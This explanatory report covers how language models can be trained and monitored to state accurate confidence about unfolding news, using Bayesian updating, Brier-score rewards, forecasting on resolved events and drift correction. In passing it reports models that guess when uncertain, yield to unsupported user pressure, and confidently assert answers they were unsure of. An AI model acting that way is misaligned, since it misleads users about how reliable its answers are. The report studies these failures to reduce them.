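| Five outlets repeat the noon report | Stay at about 30% and explain that all five cite the first | Counting copies as new evidence |
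| The first outlet retracts its report | Return to 10% | Keeping a belief that has lost its support |
| The first outlet retracts, but another has its own official | Stay somewhat above 10% | Treating a retraction as proof of the opposite |
| The port publishes a new ferry timetable | No change | Moving whenever any news arrives |
| A user insists, without a source, that it was an attack | Little or no change | Yielding to pressure |
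| A user cites an official announcement, and a search confirms it | A large change | Ignoring everything users say |
| A user asks which country the port is in | Answer without a hedge | Hedging on settled facts |

Several rows come in pairs that look alike but need different responses. If every retraction in the training data led to a changed answer, the model could score well by changing its answer whenever it saw the word "retracted". Training on withdrawn statements helped Park and colleagues' models, so these examples are probably worth the effort.

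In a constructed example, the developer chooses the likelihood ratios, so Bayes' rule gives the right credence at each step. For an archived event, the developer has only the outcome and perhaps the market's odds on the day. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market odds as the source of reward as a trade-off between variance and bias. Single outcomes are noisy, while market odds are steadier but include the market's mistakes.

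### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 0.3 chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "not yet known" scores 0. A model trained to maximise its score will therefore guess, and the scoring doesn't reward it for expressing uncertainty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that when a test grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviewed graded this way. The argument also applies to models with search, because a guess can still earn credit when a search finds nothing conclusive.

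Unfolding events make the problem worse. If a grader judges the noon answer about the port by what investigators found the next day, "not yet known" counts as a failure, even though nobody knew the cause at noon.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the guess above scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average, so the model should decline to answer. This works for ordinary written answers because the model never has to give a number. But a single threshold only determines whether the model answers or declines, and some readers need the probability itself.

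If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the model earns the most on average by reporting its honest probability. For a claim with a 0.3 chance of being true, stating 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, stating 0.5 earns −0.25 and stating 1 earns −0.70. Because the first two rewards are so close, a developer needs many examples before the reward can reliably separate a careful estimate from a habitual answer of 0.5.

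### Imitating good answers

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a finished model continues its next-word training on examples of good behaviour. For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues recorded how a large Qwen model from Alibaba searched and forecast at 3,965 points in 1,028 events, then trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate it. The smaller model's Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. (With several possible outcomes, this version of the score adds up the squared errors and can reach 2.)

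These gains are less impressive than they look, because giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. The untrained model did worse than that, and training made it only slightly better. Imitation also passes on the larger model's mistakes.

Training a model to imitate well-reasoned guesses can work better than training it to imitate correct answers. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the customer wanted. It has to work out from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

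The researchers prepared two sets of training conversations. In one, the assistant always recommends the flight the customer wants, as if it already knew the customer's preferences. In the other, the assistant is a program that starts with all possible preferences equally probable, updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends accordingly. It is often wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds, Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights had these accuracies:

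| Training | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Correct answers | 61% |
| The Bayesian program's answers | 76% |
| The Bayesian program itself | 81% |

The likely reason is that nothing in the first round reveals which flight is correct. A model trained to imitate correct answers learns to commit without evidence, whereas the program bases its guesses only on information the model also has. In the port example, the training answer for noon should therefore be "probably not, about a 30% chance". "It was a welding fire" is true, but training on it would teach the model to assert things nobody yet knows.

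The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products from written descriptions. The product result is more encouraging for news, because an exact Bayesian program for shopping would be hard to write. A developer could train a model on artificial events with known likelihood ratios and hope that the skill carries over to real reports. But inferring shopping preferences is still very different from weighing conflicting news stories, and Qiu and colleagues trained no model with more than 9 billion weights.

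In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two trained versions of Gemma. The version that had imitated the program agreed with its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that had imitated correct answers. Simple classifiers could recover the program's beliefs about the customer from the internal activity of both versions, but did so more accurately for the version that had imitated the program.

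The internal beliefs of the model trained on correct answers also contained more information than its recommendations reflected. Copying the other model's beliefs into it improved its recommendations but did not fully close the gap. Imitating the Bayesian program therefore seems to have changed both the model's beliefs and how it used them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a way of scoring them. The model writes several answers to a question, software gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more probable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give both an answer and a confidence *q*, and rewarded the two together. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

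reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

The first term is necessary whenever the model chooses its own answer. Without it, an honest guess with a 0.3 chance of being right scores −0.21 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores a perfect 0. With the full reward, the honest guess averages 0.09 and beats the absurd answer. If the squared error were replaced with the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, the absurd answer would win again, because the honest guess would average about −0.31. For a fixed claim, such as "the explosion was deliberate", the negative Brier score is enough, since the model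 cannot swap the claim for an easier one.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third and removed both in the rest, so the model practised on complete and incomplete evidence. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

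| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The added term barely reduced accuracy. Rewarding right answers alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar tests, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess. Asking that model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so prompting was a poor substitute for training. The model trained with the added term still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it often gave competing answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

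The reward also gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, barely more than giving up. Chandak and colleagues used an equivalent reward for forecasting, and their model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples, so they added a separate reward for accuracy. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the same guess earns 0.0525 on average, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to look for an answer.

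The way a training algorithm scales rewards can undermine any of the rewards above. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Ye and colleagues show in *AlphaBet* that this division can push the model towards the wrong probability.

When a claim has a 0.10 chance of being true and the model's forecasts cluster around that value, small differences between forecasts change the Brier score nine times as much if the claim proves true as if it proves false. Dividing by the spread of the scores removes this factor of nine, so the true cases count for too little. Training then pushes forecasts toward odds of about 1/81, a probability of 0.012, instead of 1/9. In the experiments, the standard version, which includes the division, made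 forecasts too extreme while accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. The remedy is to leave out the division.

### Learning from how events turned out

The same rewards work for forecasts of real events, with the eventual outcomes serving as the answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version in which a model forecast open questions and trained on their outcomes each day. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training.

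These methods usually ask for one forecast per event, which gives a model little practice at revising. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues instead had a model search the news and forecast the same event on several dates, and scored every forecast against the outcome. They compared this with training on one date per event, using the same 1,028 events:

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score on later events |
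|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 |
| Trained on several dates, with notes carried between them | 0.630 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. In forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, it improved the score by 0.072, compared with only 0.017 in the last three days. This is promising for breaking news, where there is little evidence at first. However, in the best version the model starts afresh on each date, so it was learning to judge the evidence at each stage rather than to revise an earlier answer. The notes may have failed to help because the model was not rewarded for writing notes that improved a later forecast.

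To test whether training had improved the model's searching or its judgement of evidence, the researchers swapped the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. With the trained model's articles, the untrained model's score improved by 0.016. With the untrained model's articles, the trained model improved on the untrained model's score by 0.060. Most of the gain therefore came from better judgement of the evidence, and less from better searching.

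Training can also change how much a model searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. In *Forecast-Dojo*, the model that imitated a larger one also improved, but its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of progress.

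A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If a claim has a 0.3 chance of being true, an overconfident forecast of 0.9 will score better than the correct forecast of 0.3 in three cases out of ten. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome can also train it to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. Training on more events reduces the noise, but adding forecasts of the same event on more dates helps less, because they all share one outcome. The 3,965 forecasts in *AlphaBet*'s training data cover only 1,028 outcomes. Some questions, such as who ordered an attack, may never be settled.

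### Learning how much each piece of evidence is worth

A model can reach a good final forecast even if it revises its belief too much or too little along the way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) measures these revisions separately. The researchers built 96,000 training examples from published biology, each with a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene more active in a cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 related experimental results and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

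After each result, the model multiplies its odds that the hypothesis is true by some factor. The researchers compared the logarithm of that factor with the logarithm of the factor by which the odds had really changed, and summarised the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the model overreacts. Before training, Qwen3-30B had a slope of 0.13 when answering without written reasoning. When it multiplied its odds by 16, the evidence justified multiplying them by only about 1.4.

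After reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, the same model, now called Ibis0, had a slope of 0.89, so the same step would justify a factor of about 12. Ibis0 was the only model tested whose margin of error included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between the model's slopes before and after this training. The overreaction differs from EvolveCast's results, probably because these experiments bear directly on the question.

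A second version of Ibis0, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, made the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.177. But its slope was only 0.41, which means it overreacts to each new result. A developer who chose between the two versions by their final scores would pick the wrong one for a chatbot that answers after every report.

When the researchers trained the second version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. It kept between 26% and 70% of the full model's improvement in Brier score, depending on the area. The calibration result may be too optimistic, because exactly half the hypotheses in every area were true. In news, the share of early reports that prove true varies with the kind of event.

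### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

Users supply evidence as well as pressure, and training a model to resist pressure can make it respond worse to evidence. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models debate trivia questions. At each turn, they generated several alternative replies, some receptive and some stubborn, and continued the debate from each to see how many correct answers it led to. They then paired the replies and trained the model to make the better one in each pair more probable. Half the pairs rewarded holding firm and half rewarded giving way.

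They compared this with training on only one kind of pair. Llama 3.1-70B gave these results:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, then 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2%, then 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9%, then 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist has the best result in the first column, and it hardly ever changed its answer when challenged. But its initial answers were often wrong, though its accuracy varied widely between training runs. On a test that mixed good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%, while training only to resist made models reject good and bad arguments alike.

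Shapira and colleagues found in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was reluctant to accept even trustworthy sources. This resembles the overcorrection in these older models, though it may have a different cause.

The method has a further weakness when used for news. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a trained model changed its answer when the alternative seemed more plausible to it than its current one. That works for trivia, which the model may have partly learned, but the capture of a president would have seemed implausible to any model trained before it happened. The debates therefore also need cases in which an unlikely claim is true and has a good source.

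### Putting new facts into the weights

All these methods train habits, and the model gets its facts from the reports it reads. A developer could instead put the facts into the model's weights, either by fine-tuning it on recent articles or by editing the weights to change a particular answer.

The small model that Hase and colleagues edited repeated the inserted facts but almost never changed the answers that depended on them. A developer should therefore test an inserted fact by asking the model about its consequences. For example, a model that has fully learned that a port has closed should also predict that the port's ferries will stop.

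Insertion can also make the model worse at things it already does well. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and others that fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false statements and later increased them. This kind of fine-tuning probably trains the model to assert things its earlier training gave it no basis for. Even a little training on something other than facts can do harm. When Damani and colleagues first trained a mathematics model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, its later calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without those examples.

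For an unfolding event, the larger problem is that weights don't keep a fact attached to its source. Suppose a developer had trained the noon report about the port into a model. At four o'clock, the developer would have no entry to delete and no link from the retracted report to the beliefs that rested on it. They would have to train the model again and hope that the second change reached everything the first had affected. With retrieval, the article keeps its date and source, and the developer can remove it or mark it as retracted in seconds.

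Retrieval can also fail, for example when the model doesn't search or when false articles sway it. These failures come from habits that the training described above can improve. Good habits also stay useful for much longer than facts do, since five copies of one story will still be weak evidence next year. Training facts into the weights makes more sense once they are settled, especially for a model that has to work offline. Dated training text would then help the model keep old and new facts apart.

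### Signs that the training has gone wrong

A model that hedges on everything may have seen too few settled questions in training. Its average score may not show this, so the developer should look at the spread of its stated probabilities and check whether it hedges on simple facts, for example by answering "Paris, as far as I know" when asked for the capital of France.

Fixed disclaimers usually come from supervised examples that repeat the same wording, or from a grader that rewards any caveat. A developer can test for them by giving the model two versions of a story, one based on an unnamed official and the other on a published investigation. If both answers end with "details may change", the model has learned to repeat a phrase regardless of the evidence. Training examples should vary the wording and state specifically what is uncertain in each hedge.

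A model that yields to any objection often looks open-minded, especially if the test includes only questions it first got wrong. The developer should challenge right and wrong answers equally often, with and without evidence. The model should change its answer much more often when the objection comes with a good source. A model that never changes its answer needs the same test, since it may have learned only to resist.

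A model can forecast well and still write poor answers, and this failure is the hardest to notice. Chandak and colleagues report that the calibration their model gained from forecasting carried over to other standard tests. Those tests require a confidence with each answer, whereas someone asking a chatbot about the port only reads a paragraph. A model may also fail to use good beliefs when it answers. Qiu and colleagues found that flight recommendations calculated from a model's stated beliefs about the customer were generally better than those it gave directly.

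Training should therefore include ordinary questions that don't ask for a confidence number. A second model can read each answer and estimate what probability a reader would infer from it. The first model's reward can then be based on that estimate. If a model enters 0.31 in a confidence box but tells users "Officials say the explosion was deliberate", this reward would penalise the model for the sentence users read.

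## Keeping stated confidence accurate as the world changes

Training can at best make a model's confidence accurate for the facts, questions and sources in its training data. The weights then stay fixed while all three keep changing. This change, called drift, can make the model poorly calibrated even though the way it answers has not changed since release.

### Three kinds of drift

A model's stated confidence can become too high when the true answers change after its training cutoff. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its answers to questions such as who holds an office or runs a company, and 90% of them are right at its cutoff. A year later, a quarter of the true answers have changed. If the changes equally affected questions the model had right and wrong, three-quarters of its right answers still hold, so it is now right 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the time. It still states 90% confidence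 because its weights haven't changed.

The model's expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.27, so it would now do better by stating 50% confidence on every question, which scores 0.25. Stating 67.5% on every question would improve the score to 0.22. The model could do better still by adjusting its confidence for the chance that each fact has expired, as discussed earlier. Suppose all the changes fell on half of the questions. The model would then be right 90% of the time on stable facts and 45% of the time on changeable ones, and stating those two figures as its confidence would score 0.17.

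The mix of questions can change while the facts stay the same. Suppose another model also states 90% confidence in every answer, but is right on 95% of background questions and 70% of questions about developing events. If one question in five concerns a developing event, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and it looks well calibrated. If a war breaks out and half the questions now concern developing events, its accuracy drops to 82.5%. The model was always underconfident on background questions and overconfident on developing events, but the two errors cancelled out in the original mix.

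Within a single event, first reports are less reliable than later ones. Suppose that reports citing an unnamed official have a typical likelihood ratio of 4 over the life of an event, but only 2 in the first hour. A model that had learned the typical figure would raise its credence from 0.10 to 0.31 after such a report about the port in the first hour, when the evidence supported only 0.18. A week later, when such reports are more reliable than usual, using the typical figure would leave the model underconfident.

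Search corrects outdated facts, but it also makes a model depend more on reports. A chatbot with search can therefore have the latest news and still be overconfident during an event's first hour.

### How accuracy falls as training data ages

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the effect of ageing with Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated from daily news. Software picks six articles a day from outlets such as CNN and NPR, and a language model writes questions that the article answers but that nobody could have answered with certainty the day before. The study used 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Questions from before a model's training cutoff test its memory, and later ones test its forecasting.

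| Type of question | Average accuracy at the start | Average accuracy at the end | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 64.7% | 50.7% | 50% |
| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 51.7% | 25% |

Many models' accuracy fell faster after their knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4% a year before its cutoff of April 2023 and 19% a year after it. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 81% of true-or-false questions from 2020 but 64% of those from 2024.

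Part of the measured decline comes from cautious models refusing to answer, which harms calibration much less than a confident mistake does. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and two Mistral models refused so often that they scored below 50% on true-or-false questions.

To test retrieval, the researchers gave models the five most relevant articles published up to a chosen cutoff date. Articles newer than a model's training data generally helped, but older ones sometimes made Llama 3-8B less accurate than it was with no articles. Accuracy still declined over the five years, whatever the cutoff date. When given the article that contained the answer, models got about 90% of questions right, but most still did worse on later questions.

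Dai and colleagues conclude that retrieval cannot fully make up for outdated training, because the model's internal picture of the world is out of date. That may be right, but the questions could also have become harder. Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers switched to different question-writing models in October 2024. Accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021 in every model tested, even those with much later cutoffs. The researchers suspect that training data contains more text from before that date, which would explain the pattern without any change in the questions.

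Daily Oracle still produces questions every day, but these results cover only models from 2024 and earlier. The closest equivalent for 2026 is the two-week trial by Suzgun and colleagues, which tested chatbots on same-day news. The chatbots did much better with web search than without it. Live search seems to help much more than five archived articles did, although the trial's questions covered facts that had already been published, which are easier than forecasts.

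In a narrower test of newer models, *HALLMARK* (July 2026) had them judge whether academic citations were real. The test included 448 entries from 2024 and 2025 that were partly or wholly newer than the models' training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-positive rate of 59.5%, so it flagged most of the genuine papers as suspect. ChatGPT made the same mistake about Venezuela when it treated the lack of a record as evidence against a claim. Qwen3-235B was among the worst models despite having one of the latest training cutoffs, so a recent cutoff was not enough to prevent the mistake. *HALLMARK* attributes most of the difference between models to how developers had trained them to abstain.

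### Confidence that does not fall

Falling accuracy would do less harm if models sounded less sure when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and recorded whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

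The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so wrong answers were about 2.2 times as likely to carry a hedge. About 44% of all the answers were wrong. A reader who saw a hedge should have raised their estimate of the chance of a mistake from 44% to 64%, and one who saw no hedge should have lowered it only to 40%.

The study summarises this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the signal, here hedging, marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The wrong answer is hedged and the right one isn't in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22% of such pairs, and the two tie in 70%. Adding half of the ties to the 22% gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The raters' finer scale, which also separated plain statements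 from emphatic ones, gave 0.56.

The 75.3% figure is somewhat too high here because the raters did not count "likely" as a hedge. Half the questions were also deliberately incomplete, which is unusual in a test of factual knowledge. But hedging was hardly a better signal of error on the complete questions, where models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones. The study shows that models' ordinary wording is a poor warning of error. Sadi and colleagues also planned 30 questions about events after the models' cutoffs but never ran them, so the study did not test how the wording changes as facts age.

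Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether common signals of a model's uncertainty can identify facts that have become outdated. They collected dated histories of 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a football club or owns a company, and noted which had changed after each of six models' cutoffs. The signals included how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and classifiers that detect uncertainty in its internal activity. Their AUROC for picking out the changed facts was between 0.49 and 0.56, about as good as random guessing.

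A model's uncertainty reflects how clearly its training text supported an answer, so it doesn't change when later events make that answer outdated. When Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it was repeating a claim that had once been true and widely reported.

Models can be even more confident in answers they invent than in their other mistakes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) studied models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their confidence in invented answers averaged 0.84 before they worked on the question and 0.76 afterwards, both higher than for reasoning errors or gaps in knowledge.

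### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran before release. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reviewed these documents up to those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro and found that none since OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a calibration metric. They argue that developers should report calibration as standard, partly because an overconfident model also fails to use its tools. A model that is wrongly sure of an old fact may never search for the news that would correct it.

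Some system cards report how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model answers without search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining earns nothing. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. It declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

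A net score can hide that difference. A model that gets 70% right and 13% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 77% right and 20% wrong. Answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure, but that threshold is too low for naming a suspect. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, shows why both rates matter. According to the newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know.

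The cards also include findings without a rate. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The card for the newer Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as poorly calibrated about how novel its ideas were in a biology exercise.

Each of these results comes from a single round of tests, so none shows whether a model's stated confidence stays accurate over time. A developer could measure this by asking the model the same questions about changeable facts every month after release and grading its answers against the current facts. The developer could then publish the error rate and the average stated confidence for each month.

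### Recalibrating on recent answers

The developer can also use the results of such a monthly check to correct the model's stated confidence. The developer groups recent answers with known outcomes by stated confidence and calculates how often the answers in each group were right. If the model was right on 135 of the last 200 answers it gave at 90%, software replaces 90% with 67.5% in new answers before the user sees them, without changing the model's weights.

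The developer has to choose how far back to look. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 67.5% over a year, and people can check 100 answers a month. A long window includes answers from when the model was more accurate, so the corrected figure is still too high. A short window has fewer answers, so chance affects it more. The table gives the typical size of each error and their total (the square root of the sum of their squares), all in percentage points.

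| Window | Answers | Error from older data | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 300 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 600 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 |

Three months is the best of these choices here, but faster drift would favour a shorter window. After an abrupt change, such as an election, the developer should discard earlier results for the affected offices.

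Applying the same confidence correction to all questions would make the model underconfident about capital cities and leave it overconfident about football coaches. The developer should therefore keep separate records for stable facts, changeable facts, developing events, and reports from the first hours of an event. Each division leaves fewer answers in each group and increases random error, which limits how many groups the developer can use.

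### Adjusting a set of possible answers

A system can give a set of answers instead of a corrected percentage, and make the set large enough to include the right answer, say, 90% of the time. A family of methods called conformal inference does this. The system scores each candidate answer by how badly it fits the model's predictions, for example by taking one minus the model's probability for it. It then finds the level that 90% of past right answers scored below, and includes every candidate that scores below that level.

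Ordinary conformal inference assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Drift violates that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove it by adjusting the method after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + step × (target − miss)

- The rate is the share of past right answers that the system leaves outside its cut-off when it builds the next set. A lower rate gives a wider set.
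- The target is the share of misses the developer is willing to accept in the long run.
- The miss is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 if it included it.
- The step controls how strongly the system reacts to each outcome.

With a target miss rate of 0.10, a step of 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.10, a miss lowers the rate to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055. The next cut-off then admits 94.5% of past right answers, so the set widens. A hit instead raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105, and the set narrows slightly. Nine hits undo one miss, so the rate stays level only when one set in ten misses the right answer.

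For the port, suppose that before any report the model gives an electrical fault a probability of 0.40, a fuel leak 0.28, a welding fire 0.15, an attack 0.10 and all other causes together 0.07. At a rate of 0.10, the cut-off might be 0.12, so the system would name only the three kinds of accident. If the system had just missed on another event, the cut-off might drop to 0.08, and the system would add an attack to the list. The user would see a less specific answer because the system had recently been wrong more often than it should have been.

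The rule keeps the long-run share of misses near the target, whatever the world does. If the rate drops below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and always misses, which pushes the rate back down. Since the rate cannot wander far, the misses above and below target must nearly balance. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* outcomes the share of misses differs from the target by at most:

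(larger of the starting rate and 1 − the starting rate, plus the step) / (step × *T*)

With the numbers above, this is 19/*T*. The guarantee is almost useless after 100 outcomes, because the gap could still be 19 percentage points, but after 1,000 the gap is at most 1.9 points. Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices. That makes the sets steadier, but the formula then gives the same guarantee only after about ten times as many outcomes. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, their method kept its share of misses close to 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, while the version with a fixed rate did not.

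Gibbs and Candès predicted a single number and saw a new outcome every trading day. A chatbot's answers are harder to handle. If a company appointed someone the model has never heard of, the new name won't be among the model's candidates, and widening the set can't add it. The set then needs an entry for "someone else", and when that entry is included, the model has good reason to search. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate. A system that listed every possible answer nine times in ten, and no answers the tenth time, would meet a target error rate of 0.10 exactly without being useful.

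### A guarantee against any sequence

The idea that a forecaster can stay calibrated without assumptions about the world is older. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses what happens. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can always make the forecasts miscalibrated by causing the event whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise.

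The forecaster can counter the opponent by choosing its forecasts partly at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, and the opponent has to choose the outcome before seeing the toss, the opponent can no longer put every forecast on the wrong side. Foster and Vohra proved that, for any sequence of events, suitable randomising brings the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies in the long run.

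Long-run calibration can take a very large number of forecasts. One way to measure calibration error is to compare, for each probability the forecaster has used, the number of events that happened with the number that probability implied, and then add up the gaps. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows in proportion to *T* to the power 2/3, where *T* is the number of forecasts, so the bound on the error per forecast shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of *T*. Leaving aside a constant factor, that is 0.1 after a thousand forecasts and 0.01 after a million. Mathematicians are still working on how far the exponent can be lowered, as in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration* (2026).

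A model can be perfectly calibrated in the long run and still give a poor answer now, because calibration does not measure how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is as well calibrated as one who gives 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day.

Someone who asks about the port needs a probability for that explosion, based on the evidence about it. The theorem doesn't ensure this, because a system could give 50% when the evidence supports 10% and still satisfy the theorem if errors in the other direction on other events offset the mistake. The guarantee would suit a company that wants to control its average error across millions of answers.

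### When outcomes arrive late or never

All these methods rely on outcomes, and in the standard versions each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Answers to questions about the news rarely arrive that quickly. They may take months to emerge or never become known. Even when an answer becomes public, a chatbot receives no feedback unless someone compares its forecast with the answer.

When outcomes arrive late, the confidence correction is out of date. If accuracy falls by about 1.9 percentage points a month, as in the window example, and outcomes take three months to arrive, the corrected confidence is about 5.6 points too high even with unlimited data. In adaptive conformal inference, a wave of misses that became known months later would widen the prediction sets after the event that caused the misses had ended.

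Missing outcomes are worse, because claims that people can check soon tend to differ from the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 90% confidence. Within a week, 60 are settled, and 57 of those prove right. The other 40 take a year to settle, and only 24 prove right. The true accuracy is 81%, but the accuracy measured after a week is 95%, so recalibrating then would raise the model's confidence when it should fall.

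The developer should therefore keep unsettled claims in the record and report how many there are. In this example, accuracy after a week could be anywhere from 57%, if all the unsettled claims prove wrong, to 97%, if they all prove right. For claims that may stay unsettled for years, the developer can instead compare the model's stated confidence with a reference credence, such as a large crowd's forecast at the time.

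A warning at the time the model answers would avoid much of the delay. Elbadry and colleagues found such a signal in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to recognise facts that had changed after the training cutoff. On facts it had not seen, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93, far better than the usual signals of doubt. The model has no information about events after its training ended, so the classifier probably detects signs that a change was due, such as how long someone had already held a post.

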